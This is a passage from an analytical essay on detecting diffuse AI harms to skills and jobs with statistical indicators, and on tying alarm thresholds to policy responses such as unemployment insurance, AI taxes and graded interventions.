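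That figure assumes that analysts know the true mean and standard deviation. If the reviewers' normal rate were really 23%, the small error would build up each month, and the chart would raise a false alarm after about a year and a half on average. A trend that began before AI would also build up, so analysts should compare each reading with the level that trend predicts.

### How a rolling baseline hides a slow harm

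Many disease-monitoring systems compare each reading with the recent past, which is useful when there is no long history. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for several common versions. One version, C1, raises an alarm when the current reading is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the previous seven. This works for an outbreak that appears suddenly, but it can miss a slow harm, which becomes part of the baseline and raises it.

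A perfectly steady rise will never trigger C1, however steep it is. If the share of missed errors grows by one percentage point a month, the mean of the previous seven months is always 4 points below the current reading, and their standard deviation is 2.16 points. The current reading is then 4 ÷ 2.16 = 1.85 standard deviations above the mean every month, well short of the three that C1 requires. Doubling the speed of the rise doubles both the gap and the standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same.

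A version called C2 leaves a gap of two periods between the baseline and the current reading, to keep the start of an outbreak out of the baseline. It comes slightly closer to raising an alarm, at 6 ÷ 2.16 = 2.78, but still doesn't raise one. The share of errors that reviewers miss could rise from 20% to 56% in three years without triggering either version. A third version, C3, adds up recent excesses and would catch a rise this steep, but it would probably miss a drift that was small compared with the usual monthly variation. *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* notes that such short baselines assume a fairly stable background.

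CDC's influenza threshold also moves. The same formula gave a national threshold of 2.2% in December 2018, so a week at 2.8% would have counted as high then but not in 2025–26. Part of the increase may come from a broader definition of influenza-like illness that CDC adopted in 2021–22. The movement causes few problems for CDC because it wants to detect each winter's epidemic. An indicator of lost skill needs to capture long-term change, so analysts should compare it with a fixed reference period. They can also use a rolling baseline to catch sudden jumps.

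### The Sahm rule and its 2024 alarm

Economists have a well-known alarm for recessions. Claudia Sahm designed it so that the US government could commit in advance to sending out relief when a recession began, as she explained to Krugman (2025), in *An Interview With Claudia Sahm*. The official declaration comes much later. As defined by Sahm, in *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator (SAHMREALTIME)*, the rule signals the start of a recession when:

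*three-month average unemployment rate − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points*

If the lowest average of the past year was 3.6%, the alarm goes off at 4.1%.

*Has the Recession Started?* (2024) found that the Sahm rule made no errors between January 1960 and December 2022. Sahm chose the 0.5 threshold by looking at past US recessions, which makes that record less impressive. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026), which covers a longer period, lists false alarms in 1934, 1947 and 1959. Sahm told Krugman that there was nothing magical about the threshold and that it might not suit other countries.

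In 2024, Sahm's indicator rose from 0.30 in March to 0.43 in June and 0.53 in July. When the July figure came out on 2 August, she said she was not concerned that the country was in a recession at that moment (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). She was right, as consumer spending, payrolls and business investment kept growing (Garimella, Jordà and Singh, 2025, *Tracking Labor Market Stress*). This kind of false alarm may occur because immigration, or people returning to the job market, can raise unemployment without layoffs.

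Garimella and colleagues propose a second check, which counts the states where unemployment is at least 0.5 points above its low of the past 12 months. They say the country has always been in recession when the count reached 30. In July 2024, however, the count barely passed 30, then dropped back within a month. They treat this as a success for their indicator, because in recessions since 1980 the count stayed high for months. But the 30-state rule doesn't require the count to stay high, so strictly speaking it gave a false alarm too. Requiring three months above 30 would have prevented that, but it would also delay every true alarm by two months.

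The Sahm rule can also miss a slow rise, because its baseline covers only 12 months. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points a month, the indicator would level off at 0.48. The rate could go from 4.0% to above 5.4% in three years without triggering an alarm.

The rule also misses people who never get hired. In January 2026, Sahm told Fortune (2026) that she worried when people dismissed the risk of recession because there were no layoffs, even though hiring was very low. Her indicator was only 0.07 in June 2026, although the payroll data that month showed the gap in young people's employment.

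### Counting the false alarms

A programme that tracks many indicators will have false alarms even if each indicator seldom gives one. If 20 independent indicators each have a 2% chance of a false alarm in any month, the chance of at least one is:

*1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33, or 33%*

The programme should expect about five false alarms a year. To cut the monthly chance of any false alarm to 2%, it would have to lower each indicator's false-alarm rate to about 0.1% by raising each threshold from roughly 2 standard deviations to 3.1. A harm that shifted an indicator by two standard deviations would then trigger that indicator's alarm in only 14% of months, compared with 48% before.

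A programme can also reduce false alarms by requiring two indicators to agree. Imagine 1,000 occupations, of which AI has harmed 100. An indicator detects 80% of the harmed ones but also gives a false alarm for 20% of the others. The table compares using it alone with combining it with a second indicator that is equally good and independent of the first:

| Alarm rule | True alarms | False alarms | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
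|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80 | 180 | 80% | 31% |
| Both of two indicators | 64 | 36 | 64% | 64% |
| Either of two indicators | 96 | 324 | 96% | 23% |

With one indicator, more than two-thirds of the alarms are false. Requiring both indicators to signal harm makes an alarm twice as likely to be true but misses 36 harmed occupations instead of 20. If the only response to an alarm is a closer look at the data, accepting either indicator may be worth the extra work.

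### When indicators share a cause

These calculations assume that a false alarm on one indicator doesn't make a false alarm on another more likely. A recession can break that assumption by reducing graduate hiring, training budgets and the number of people available to review work at the same time.

Suppose the economy is in recession 10% of the time, and during recessions each indicator gives a false alarm for 80% of unharmed occupations. For each indicator's overall false-alarm rate to stay at 20%, its rate in normal times must be about 13%. Averaged over recessions and normal times, both indicators then go off together for 8% of unharmed occupations instead of 4%, and the positive predictive value of a double alarm falls from 64% to 47%. During a recession, a double alarm doesn't help distinguish harmed occupations from unharmed ones, because it occurs in 64% of both.

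Pairing indicators with different weaknesses reduces the problem. A recession cuts hiring but is less likely to make nurses misjudge urgent cases in a drill, so it is a less convincing explanation if both measures worsen. Comparing high-scoring occupations with low-scoring ones also helps if recessions affect both groups about equally.

Indicators can also share a data source. Both of the California tracker's counts draw on the same claims, for example, so when both fall, neither independently confirms the other.

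### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google launched a service that estimated the share of US doctor visits for influenza-like illness from what people searched for. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) describe how it worked in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. Google compared each of the 50 million most common searches with CDC's figures from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. Its estimates came out about a day after each week ended, while CDC's took one to two weeks.

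Google's estimates explained 91% of the weekly variation in CDC's national figures during the years used to build the model, but only 64% afterwards. In the spring of 2009, the service missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic, with a peak estimate of 1.5% of visits when CDC recorded 2.7%. Google revised the model, which then overestimated the peak of the 2012–13 season at 10.6%, against CDC's 6.1%. *The Parable of Google Flu* cites a February 2013 report that Google's estimate was more than double CDC's.

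Some of the 50 million searches considered were bound to match the influenza figures by coincidence, or because they also peaked in winter. News coverage of a bad season may have led healthy people to search for symptoms. Google also kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Either change could have increased searches about influenza even if the number of cases had not risen.

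Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think the service deserves a better reputation. They point out that CDC's first figures for each week are incomplete too, and that Google's errors were much smaller outside the 2012–13 season. When they corrected Google's estimates using recent CDC data, the average squared error fell by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than CDC's own first figures. Google had ended the service in 2015.

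Data from a company's product can make a good early indicator if analysts keep correcting it against an independent source. Google Flu Trends' errors were visible only because the CDC was still counting patients. An index built from chatbot conversations usually has no such independent source. A regular survey of a representative sample, including some tests of how people perform without AI, would be slower but could provide the correction. AI companies could also publish the dates of major product changes, so that analysts would know which jumps in the data to distrust.

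### Starting without a pre-AI baseline

Many indicators of diffuse AI harm have no data from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, whereas Google had several years of CDC figures when it built Flu Trends. Archives can fill some of the gaps. A company can calculate its code review rates back to its first pull request, and a hospital that kept colonoscopy recordings from 2019 could ask experts to score them alongside recent ones. But nobody can now test how well nurses triaged patients in 2019.

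A series that starts now can only measure change from now on. If accountants would have scored 90 on a test before AI and already score 80, the baseline will be 80 and the series will miss the first 10-point loss. It would still show a further fall to 70, which is a good reason to start.

Starting early also matters because a usable baseline takes years to build. An estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about 21% with 12 monthly readings and about 12% with 36. If analysts underestimate the standard deviation by 21%, the false-alarm rate of the influenza rule rises from 2.3% to almost 6%. A monthly series that began in late 2026 would not have 36 readings until late 2029. With each year of delay, the baseline would include more of the harm. An organisation short of money could collect and store test results now and analyse them later.

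### Registering thresholds in advance

Analysts who choose the threshold after seeing the data can often produce or avoid an alarm as they wish. A study of junior hiring might have three ways to define "junior", three occupational exposure scores and two possible reference periods, for 18 combinations. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 60%. The real figure would be lower because the combinations overlap, but an analyst who reported only the most striking result could still mislead readers.

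Medical researchers limit this problem by registering a trial's main outcome before the trial begins. A monitoring programme could publish a dated plan that names the population, the data source, the denominator, the reference period and the exact alarm rule. For triage nurses, the rule might be to raise an alarm if the share of life-threatening cases they rate as less urgent exceeds its 2027 mean by two standard deviations in two successive quarterly drills.

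The plan should also list likely innocent explanations for an alarm and how analysts will test them. Sahm had good reasons to doubt her own alarm in 2024, but people can usually think of a reason why this time is different, even when the alarm is correct. For instance, if the plan lists harder practice cases as a possible explanation for worse triage scores, a group of nurses who don't use AI should take the same cases. A similar fall in their scores would support that explanation.

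The main objection to fixed rules is that they become outdated. AI tools may change what a job involves, and even CDC has revised its definition of influenza-like illness. Expert judgment can adapt, but Abraham and colleagues, who favour it, accept that analysts might draw the boundaries between phases differently. The two approaches can work together if the registered threshold determines when experts must examine the evidence and the experts decide what it means. Each expert could record a verdict before seeing the others'. The programme could then measure how often the experts agree and, where later evidence settles the matter, how often they were right.

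## Linking indicators to policy

A registered threshold determines when an indicator is abnormal, but someone still has to decide how to respond. A government can publish the number on a *dashboard* and let officials respond as they see fit. It can attach a *duty to investigate*, which requires a named body to look for the cause of an alarm by a deadline. Or it can adopt a *policy trigger*, a rule fixed in advance that ties a specific action to a specific value, such as extending unemployment benefits once unemployment passes 6%.

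### Where existing schemes fit

The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) gave the state's employment department 90 days to launch a dashboard tracking unemployment claims. The order sets no threshold for claims and doesn't require any agency to act if they rise. It also commissions reviews of early warning signals, layoff notices, severance pay and retraining, but their deadlines were set in advance, regardless of the tracker's readings. When the tracker came out, Ben Hyman of the California Policy Lab said that monitoring should continue "so that policymakers can respond appropriately" (California Governor's Office, 2026).

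California could use a single rule to add a duty to investigate. For example, if claims from high-scoring occupations in any region stayed 25% above their 2017–2019 average for three months, the department would have to publish an explanation within 60 days. Claims in the San Francisco Bay Area would probably have triggered such a rule after 2022. The tracker can't show which employers were cutting jobs or whether they had adopted AI, so investigators would have had to find out.

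Two proposals in Congress come closer to policy triggers. In March, Kumaresan (2026) reported in *AI Tax Coming?* that Senator Brian Schatz's office had drafted a bill that would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if national unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. Waiting two quarters would delay the response to a crisis by about six months.

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August 2026, would tax large AI companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% of the value of tokens, the units of data that AI models process, or 3% of revenue from AI services, whichever raises more. The rates would increase automatically as unemployment climbed above 5%. The money would pay for a new Work Protection Administration to create jobs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction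 of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A summary by PolicyRisk adds that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in extraordinary national emergencies. That exception could undo the automatic increase, because a sudden rise in unemployment might qualify as an emergency.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) matches responses to the US unemployment rate:

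| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for more people, partly funded with shares in AI companies; wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job; training grants; tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits; extra help in the worst-hit industries; payments to people whose benefits have run out and to newcomers who can't find work |
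| Above historical peaks | Long-term income replacement; new taxes, possibly including one on AI use; perhaps a basic income or a public fund that owns shares in AI companies; more public spending on work such as care |

Anthropic chose unemployment because people understand it and governments already measure it regularly. The company also recommends watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income, but does not set levels for them or link them to specific actions.

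Participation needs its own level because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so 5% unemployment means 8.5 million. If three million others lost their jobs and stopped looking, the rate would rise only to 5.1% (8.5 million out of 167 million). A serious loss among beginners would also be hard to see, since if AI kept 200,000 young people out of work, the rate would rise by only about 0.1 points even if all of them kept looking.

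The tiers work better as a planning guide than as policy triggers. Unemployment reached 10% in only one month of the Great Recession, October 2009, so a strict threshold at that level would have delayed the second set of measures for nearly the whole crisis. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8% of April 2020, the highest in the official monthly series, or the roughly 25% that economists estimate for 1933. Anthropic proposes automatic rules only for extending unemployment insurance.

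The unemployment rate also can't show whether a shock will pass. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary disruption, which calls for temporary support, from a lasting drop in demand for human work. Some measures that suit a temporary disruption could make a lasting drop worse by tying income more firmly to employment, so Anthropic expects to phase some of them out if conditions deteriorate. A trigger based on unemployment alone would keep such measures running when Anthropic would want to drop them.

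Anthropic has an interest in these choices because it sells technology that might displace workers. Its framework lists a tax on AI use only as a candidate for the highest tier, whereas the House bill would start one at today's unemployment levels or lower. However, Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from AI use while acknowledging that it would not be in his economic interest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company offers to help fund the responses it recommends and commits $350 million to policy research and a fellowship programme.

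The framework also supports rules to manage how fast firms displace workers, if disruption at the 10% level happens faster than the economy can adapt. Anthropic wants such rules to apply to every firm because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to competitors. That is a reasonable argument for common rules, but it also means Anthropic isn't offering to slow down first.

### The AI Dividend

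Alex Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, proposes an "AI Dividend" that would pay Americans directly and fund retraining and AI oversight. Bores, a New York state legislator, made the proposal while running for Congress. Any of three conditions would start the payments:

- a sustained decline in labour force participation
- "wage compression" in affected sectors
- a rapid increase in AI-driven productivity without corresponding job growth

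Bores says the programme would therefore depend on real-world conditions rather than political discretion. But his essay gives no numerical level for any of the three, so officials would still have to decide what counts as "sustained" or "rapid". The policy memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* describes payments that start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", which also gives no numerical level.

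Each condition could also occur without AI. US labour force participation fell from about 67% in 2000 to under 63% in 2024, largely because the population aged. Wage compression normally means a narrower gap between high and low pay, which can be beneficial, as it was in the US after the pandemic, when low-paid workers got the largest rises. Productivity grew quickly after the 2001 recession while employment kept falling. If any one condition is enough to trigger the programme, a false alarm from any of the three will trigger it.

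A usable rule might start payments when the share of people aged 25 to 54 who are working or looking for work has been at least one percentage point below its 2025 average for six months. Restricting the age range removes most of the effect of retirement. Anyone could check whether the condition was met, but meeting it would not show that AI caused the decline.

The money would come from a tax on tokens, changes to the tax treatment of AI investment and labour, and warrants in leading AI companies. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. A warrant to buy at $500 would earn the government nothing while the shares traded at $200, but $300 a share if they reached $800. Bores chose this design because the companies would be worth most if they succeeded in replacing human labour, which is when people would most need the dividend. The warrants would raise less if competition passed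 the gains on to AI's users as lower prices.

### Should a trigger depend on the cause?

A *cause-blind* trigger responds to a loss whatever produced it, while a *cause-specific* trigger requires evidence that AI caused the loss. Bores's conditions mix the two, since participation is cause-blind and "AI-driven productivity" is cause-specific.

Unemployment insurance is the main precedent for aid that doesn't depend on why a job was lost. Workers who lose a job through no fault of their own can claim it whether their employer lost a customer or bought software. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, is the precedent for aid tied to a specific cause. Workers had to show that imports or offshoring had contributed to their job loss to receive longer benefits, training and help with moving. Dunn, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, treats the programme as a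 starting point for "AI Adjustment Assistance", but notes that critics found its eligibility rules too narrow and its help inadequate and late. Congress let it expire in June 2022.

The choice is partly between paying too many people and missing some of those the programme is for. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people lose their jobs, 200 of them because of AI, and a review accepts 60% of the AI cases and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. If each successful applicant receives an extra $5,000, the programme pays 160 people and costs $800,000, but it misses 80 people who lost their jobs because of AI. Paying everyone reaches all 200 and costs $5 million, of which $4 million goes to people who lost their jobs for other reasons. That $4 million is wasted if the purpose is to share the gains from AI with those it displaced, but not if the purpose is to help people who have lost their income.

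Job losses would be harder to attribute to AI than to trade. Customs records show how much steel was imported, but the employers who filed layoff notices in New York would not or could not say whether AI was involved. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills and questions whether officials can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or predict which workers it will displace.

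The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* uses radiologists to show the danger of guessing which jobs AI will replace. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them. If Congress had responded with subsidies for displaced radiologists, it would have spent the money on a profession that is now more popular than ever.

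AI companies' own proposals can have the same problem. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls for cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes the general idea but warns that OpenAI's proposed support for "industry-specific displacement" would repeat the restrictive eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

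There is a strong case for providing income support regardless of what caused the job losses. If an oil shock pushed unemployment to 10%, longer benefits would help people who had lost their jobs just as much as if AI were the cause. Slowing the spread of AI in that recession would not bring the jobs back, and could deprive struggling firms of a way to cut their costs. Restricting AI therefore requires evidence about what caused the job losses, while extending benefits does not.

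The cause of unemployment matters for only one of the two purposes of the House bill's tax. The tax can raise money for jobs whatever the cause, because AI companies may be able to pay in any recession. But Casar, the bill's lead sponsor, also wants an AI tax to slow job losses, and a higher rate can do that only if AI is causing them. If unemployment rose for another reason, the tax would still go up and would discourage uses of AI that had not displaced any workers.

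One solution is to let unemployment alone start the benefits and require a second finding before any restriction. Analysts would have to show that employment had fallen more in occupations with high exposure scores than in others, and more at firms that had adopted AI than at similar firms that had not. They would also have to test rival explanations, such as remote work. This would take months, but people would receive support in the meantime.

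### How automatic benefits have worked

The US Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970, already adds 13 to 20 weeks of unemployment benefits automatically in states with high unemployment. According to Anthropic, its triggers "can fire late and unevenly". Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* attributes the programme's very limited role in recessions to flawed triggers, and counts nine times Congress had to expand benefits temporarily instead.

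Part of the problem is what the programme measures. Its standard trigger uses the *insured unemployment rate*, which counts only people claiming regular benefits. If 10% of a state's workers are unemployed but only three in ten of them claim, the insured rate is roughly 3%, below the 5% the trigger requires. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 federal finding that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified didn't apply. States may add a trigger based on total unemployment, but not all have, so workers in two states with equally bad job markets can get different help.

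The standard trigger also uses a moving baseline. A state's insured rate must be at least 120% of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. If the rate jumps to 5.5% and stays there for two years, it is then only 100% of that average, and the extra benefits stop even though jobs are no easier to find. In 2010, Congress had to let states look back three years because the test was about to cut off benefits while unemployment was still high. A gradual loss of jobs to AI might never raise the rate fast enough to meet this test.

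A faster trigger has a drawback too. Economists have simulated individuals' work histories in each state, week by week, to compare automatic rules with what Congress did. On average, rules that took effect at the onset of a recession extended benefits in healthier labour markets than past extensions had. This makes sense because unemployment is still fairly low when a recession begins and keeps rising for months, while the people who most need longer benefits are those still searching a year later.

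In the same simulations, the extensions that Congress improvised in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09 compared well in hindsight with the most common proposals for automatic rules. That weakens the claim that automatic triggers would have targeted help better. However, Congress did act in those two recessions, so they offer little evidence of how it would respond to a slow decline with no sudden crisis to force a vote. Workers also can't rely on an extension that Congress hasn't passed yet.

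Common proposals for automatic triggers would have cost almost nothing beyond what the government ended up spending, so expense is a poor reason to reject them. A sensible rule would start early but add weeks of benefits in steps as unemployment rose, and would end only when the rate had fallen back below a fixed level.

### Is unemployment insurance enough?

The Argument favors relying on ordinary unemployment insurance, which exists in all 50 states and covers workers across industries, so nobody has to predict which jobs AI will take. A universal basic income would need a huge budget and a new system to deliver it. The article also notes that industrial robots lowered employment between 1990 and 2007 without causing mass unemployment. When telephone companies automated their switchboards, the operators of the time suffered, but later generations found other work. The article acknowledges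 that unemployment insurance needs repair and that many workers can't get it.

Equitable Growth agrees about the repairs but thinks they wouldn't be enough in a large restructuring of the labour market. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and some, such as Florida and North Carolina, for only 12. Even 26 weeks plus the maximum 20 weeks of Extended Benefits would run out before a year-long job search ended. Benefits in Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages. Freelance and gig workers usually don't qualify, and neither do many people looking for their first job.

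That last gap matters a great deal because the clearest job losses in the payroll data were among young workers whom firms had not hired. A trigger that lengthens benefits does not help people who have never qualified for them. Anthropic has proposed payments that would reach these young workers, for newcomers who have searched for work for a certain time without success. The number of new hires aged 22 to 25, divided by the population of that age, would be a better trigger for such payments than the unemployment rate, and it could still be used without establishing why hiring fell.

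The deeper disagreement is about how long people will need help. SFist reports that Governor Newsom expects unemployment insurance to be insufficient, citing warnings from AI leaders that whole categories of jobs could disappear. A commenter on The Argument's article argued that if no jobs were left, the state would have to drop the time limit, then the duty to look for work, then the requirement of a previous job, and would end up with a basic income. This scenario assumes AI that can do every job more cheaply than a person. Until there is evidence of that, repairing unemployment insurance is the safer investment because it would help in any recession. But it shouldn't be the only preparation, because a government can't build a payment system for everyone in the middle of a crisis.

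### What happens when money depends on the number

Linking an indicator to money gives people a reason to manipulate it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. If hospitals lost funding for poor results in triage drills, for instance, they might rehearse the drills. The scores would then stop predicting performance in a real outage, as Goodhart's law suggests, and the rehearsals would take time from more useful training, which is the kind of distortion Campbell described.

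For example, when hospitals in England had to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours, researchers found that a conspicuous number left in the last few minutes before the limit. Some staff may have worked faster as the deadline approached, but medical need doesn't explain why so many patients left just before it.

Firms could easily distort counts of layoffs by cause. From January 2027, California employers who lay off 50 or more people must state in their notices if AI or other automation caused the cuts "in whole or in substantial part". According to the National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026), they must also list the jobs and functions affected and the type of technology, and the state will publish quarterly totals. An employer could avoid disclosing AI's role by blaming a reorganisation, or by cutting 120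 jobs in three well-spaced rounds of 40.

Whether firms report too many or too few AI layoffs depends on what the label triggers. If it led to a tax, firms would report too few. Dunn suggests that states could automatically enrol workers in extra benefits when they receive a layoff notice. If only notices that mentioned AI qualified, workers and unions would press employers to mention it, and employers might agree because the state would be paying. Either way, the quarterly total would no longer be a useful indicator.

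Agencies can shift numbers too. A state that makes its benefit application harder will have fewer claimants, a lower insured unemployment rate and less chance of having to pay its share of Extended Benefits. AI providers could respond to a flat tax per token by redesigning their models to fit more text into each token. The tax in the House bill is harder to avoid because it is based on the value of tokens or revenue, whichever yields more tax, and covers certain dealings with affiliated companies.

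Several defences would help:

- *Let someone else collect the data.* No single firm can move the national unemployment rate, which comes from a government survey of households. Skill tests need similar independence, with outside examiners choosing the cases and the people who take them.
- *Avoid cliffs.* If a hospital loses $1 million as soon as its nurses miss 10% of urgent cases, one that is at 10.1% can save the whole sum by dropping a few hard cases. If it loses $10,000 for every tenth of a point above 9%, getting from 10.1% to 9.9% saves only $20,000.
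- *Audit at random and make lying expensive.* If hiding AI's role saves a firm $100,000 and the state audits 5% of notices, the penalty has to exceed $2 million before honesty is the cheaper choice.
- *Keep one measure free of consequences.* A small survey of laid-off workers that affects nobody's taxes or benefits would give people less reason to distort it. If it diverged from the official count, analysts would know that one of them had gone wrong.

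These defences cost money, and the penalty in the third defence would be out of proportion for a small employer. Auditing more notices would allow a lower penalty. For many diffuse harms, it would be simpler to avoid tying large sums to the indicator.

### Matching the response to the evidence

How strong an alarm has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the alarm's positive predictive value, *B* the benefit of acting when the harm is real, and *C* the cost of acting when it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when:

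*p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)*

With invented values, three possible responses to a suspected loss of skill compare as follows:

| Response | *B* | *C* | Positive predictive value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Required practice without AI | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Limits on the AI tool | 2 | 6 | 75% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 occupations, 31% of alarms from one indicator were true, compared with 64% when two independent indicators agreed. One indicator would therefore justify an audit, and two would also justify required practice, but neither would be enough to justify limiting the tool. People will disagree about *B* and *C*, but writing them down shows whether they disagree about the evidence or about the stakes.

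The main objection to graded responses is that they may come too late. If a skill disappears when the last people who have it retire, waiting until the evidence reaches 75% could leave nobody to teach it. The formula can allow for this because an irreversible loss increases *B*, which lowers the required value. Before anyone has proved a decline, a government could also take cheap steps to keep the skill alive, such as paying some experienced staff to continue working without AI.

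For triage nurses, a hospital regulator could fix the whole sequence in advance:

1. *Alarm.* Results in the quarterly drills cross their registered threshold.
2. *Audit.* Within four weeks, outside examiners retest a random group with new cases, alongside nurses who don't use the tool.
3. *Required practice.* If the audit confirms the decline, every nurse does one four-hour session a month without the tool, and each shift must include enough nurses who have passed the drill to run triage alone.
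4. *Limits.* If scores haven't recovered after two more quarters, nurses must record their own rating before the tool shows its suggestion.
5. *Exit.* The extra requirements end after two successive drills at the normal level.

In a department with 40 nurses, the practice would take 160 hours a month, about one full-time nurse's hours. That is manageable even if the alarm later proves false. Drill results should not affect any nurse's pay or job, because nurses who feared for their jobs would have good reason to memorise cases or avoid the test.

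A similar sequence could work for code review. If reviewers missed more planted errors than before, a company could first have outsiders inspect a sample of recent changes. If the inspection confirmed a problem, the company could require a person to explain each change to critical parts of the program before merging it. A fall in the share of changes that people review should lead only to the inspection, since automated review may have made up for it.

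Indicators of shared knowledge justify milder action. If more references in new scientific papers fail to support the claims that cite them, journals could start checking a random sample of references before publication. If people open fewer sources, a government could fund a study that uses planted errors to test whether they also miss more mistakes. If research proposals become more alike, a funder could reserve some grants for unusual approaches, though only in fields where variety matters.

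A decline in the accuracy of public beliefs should trigger only a published investigation, because a government could use a low score to suppress dissent. If investigators found, for example, that a widely used chatbot was giving wrong answers about a new tax rule, the tax authority could publish the right answer prominently and ask the provider to correct the chatbot, without needing any new power over speech.
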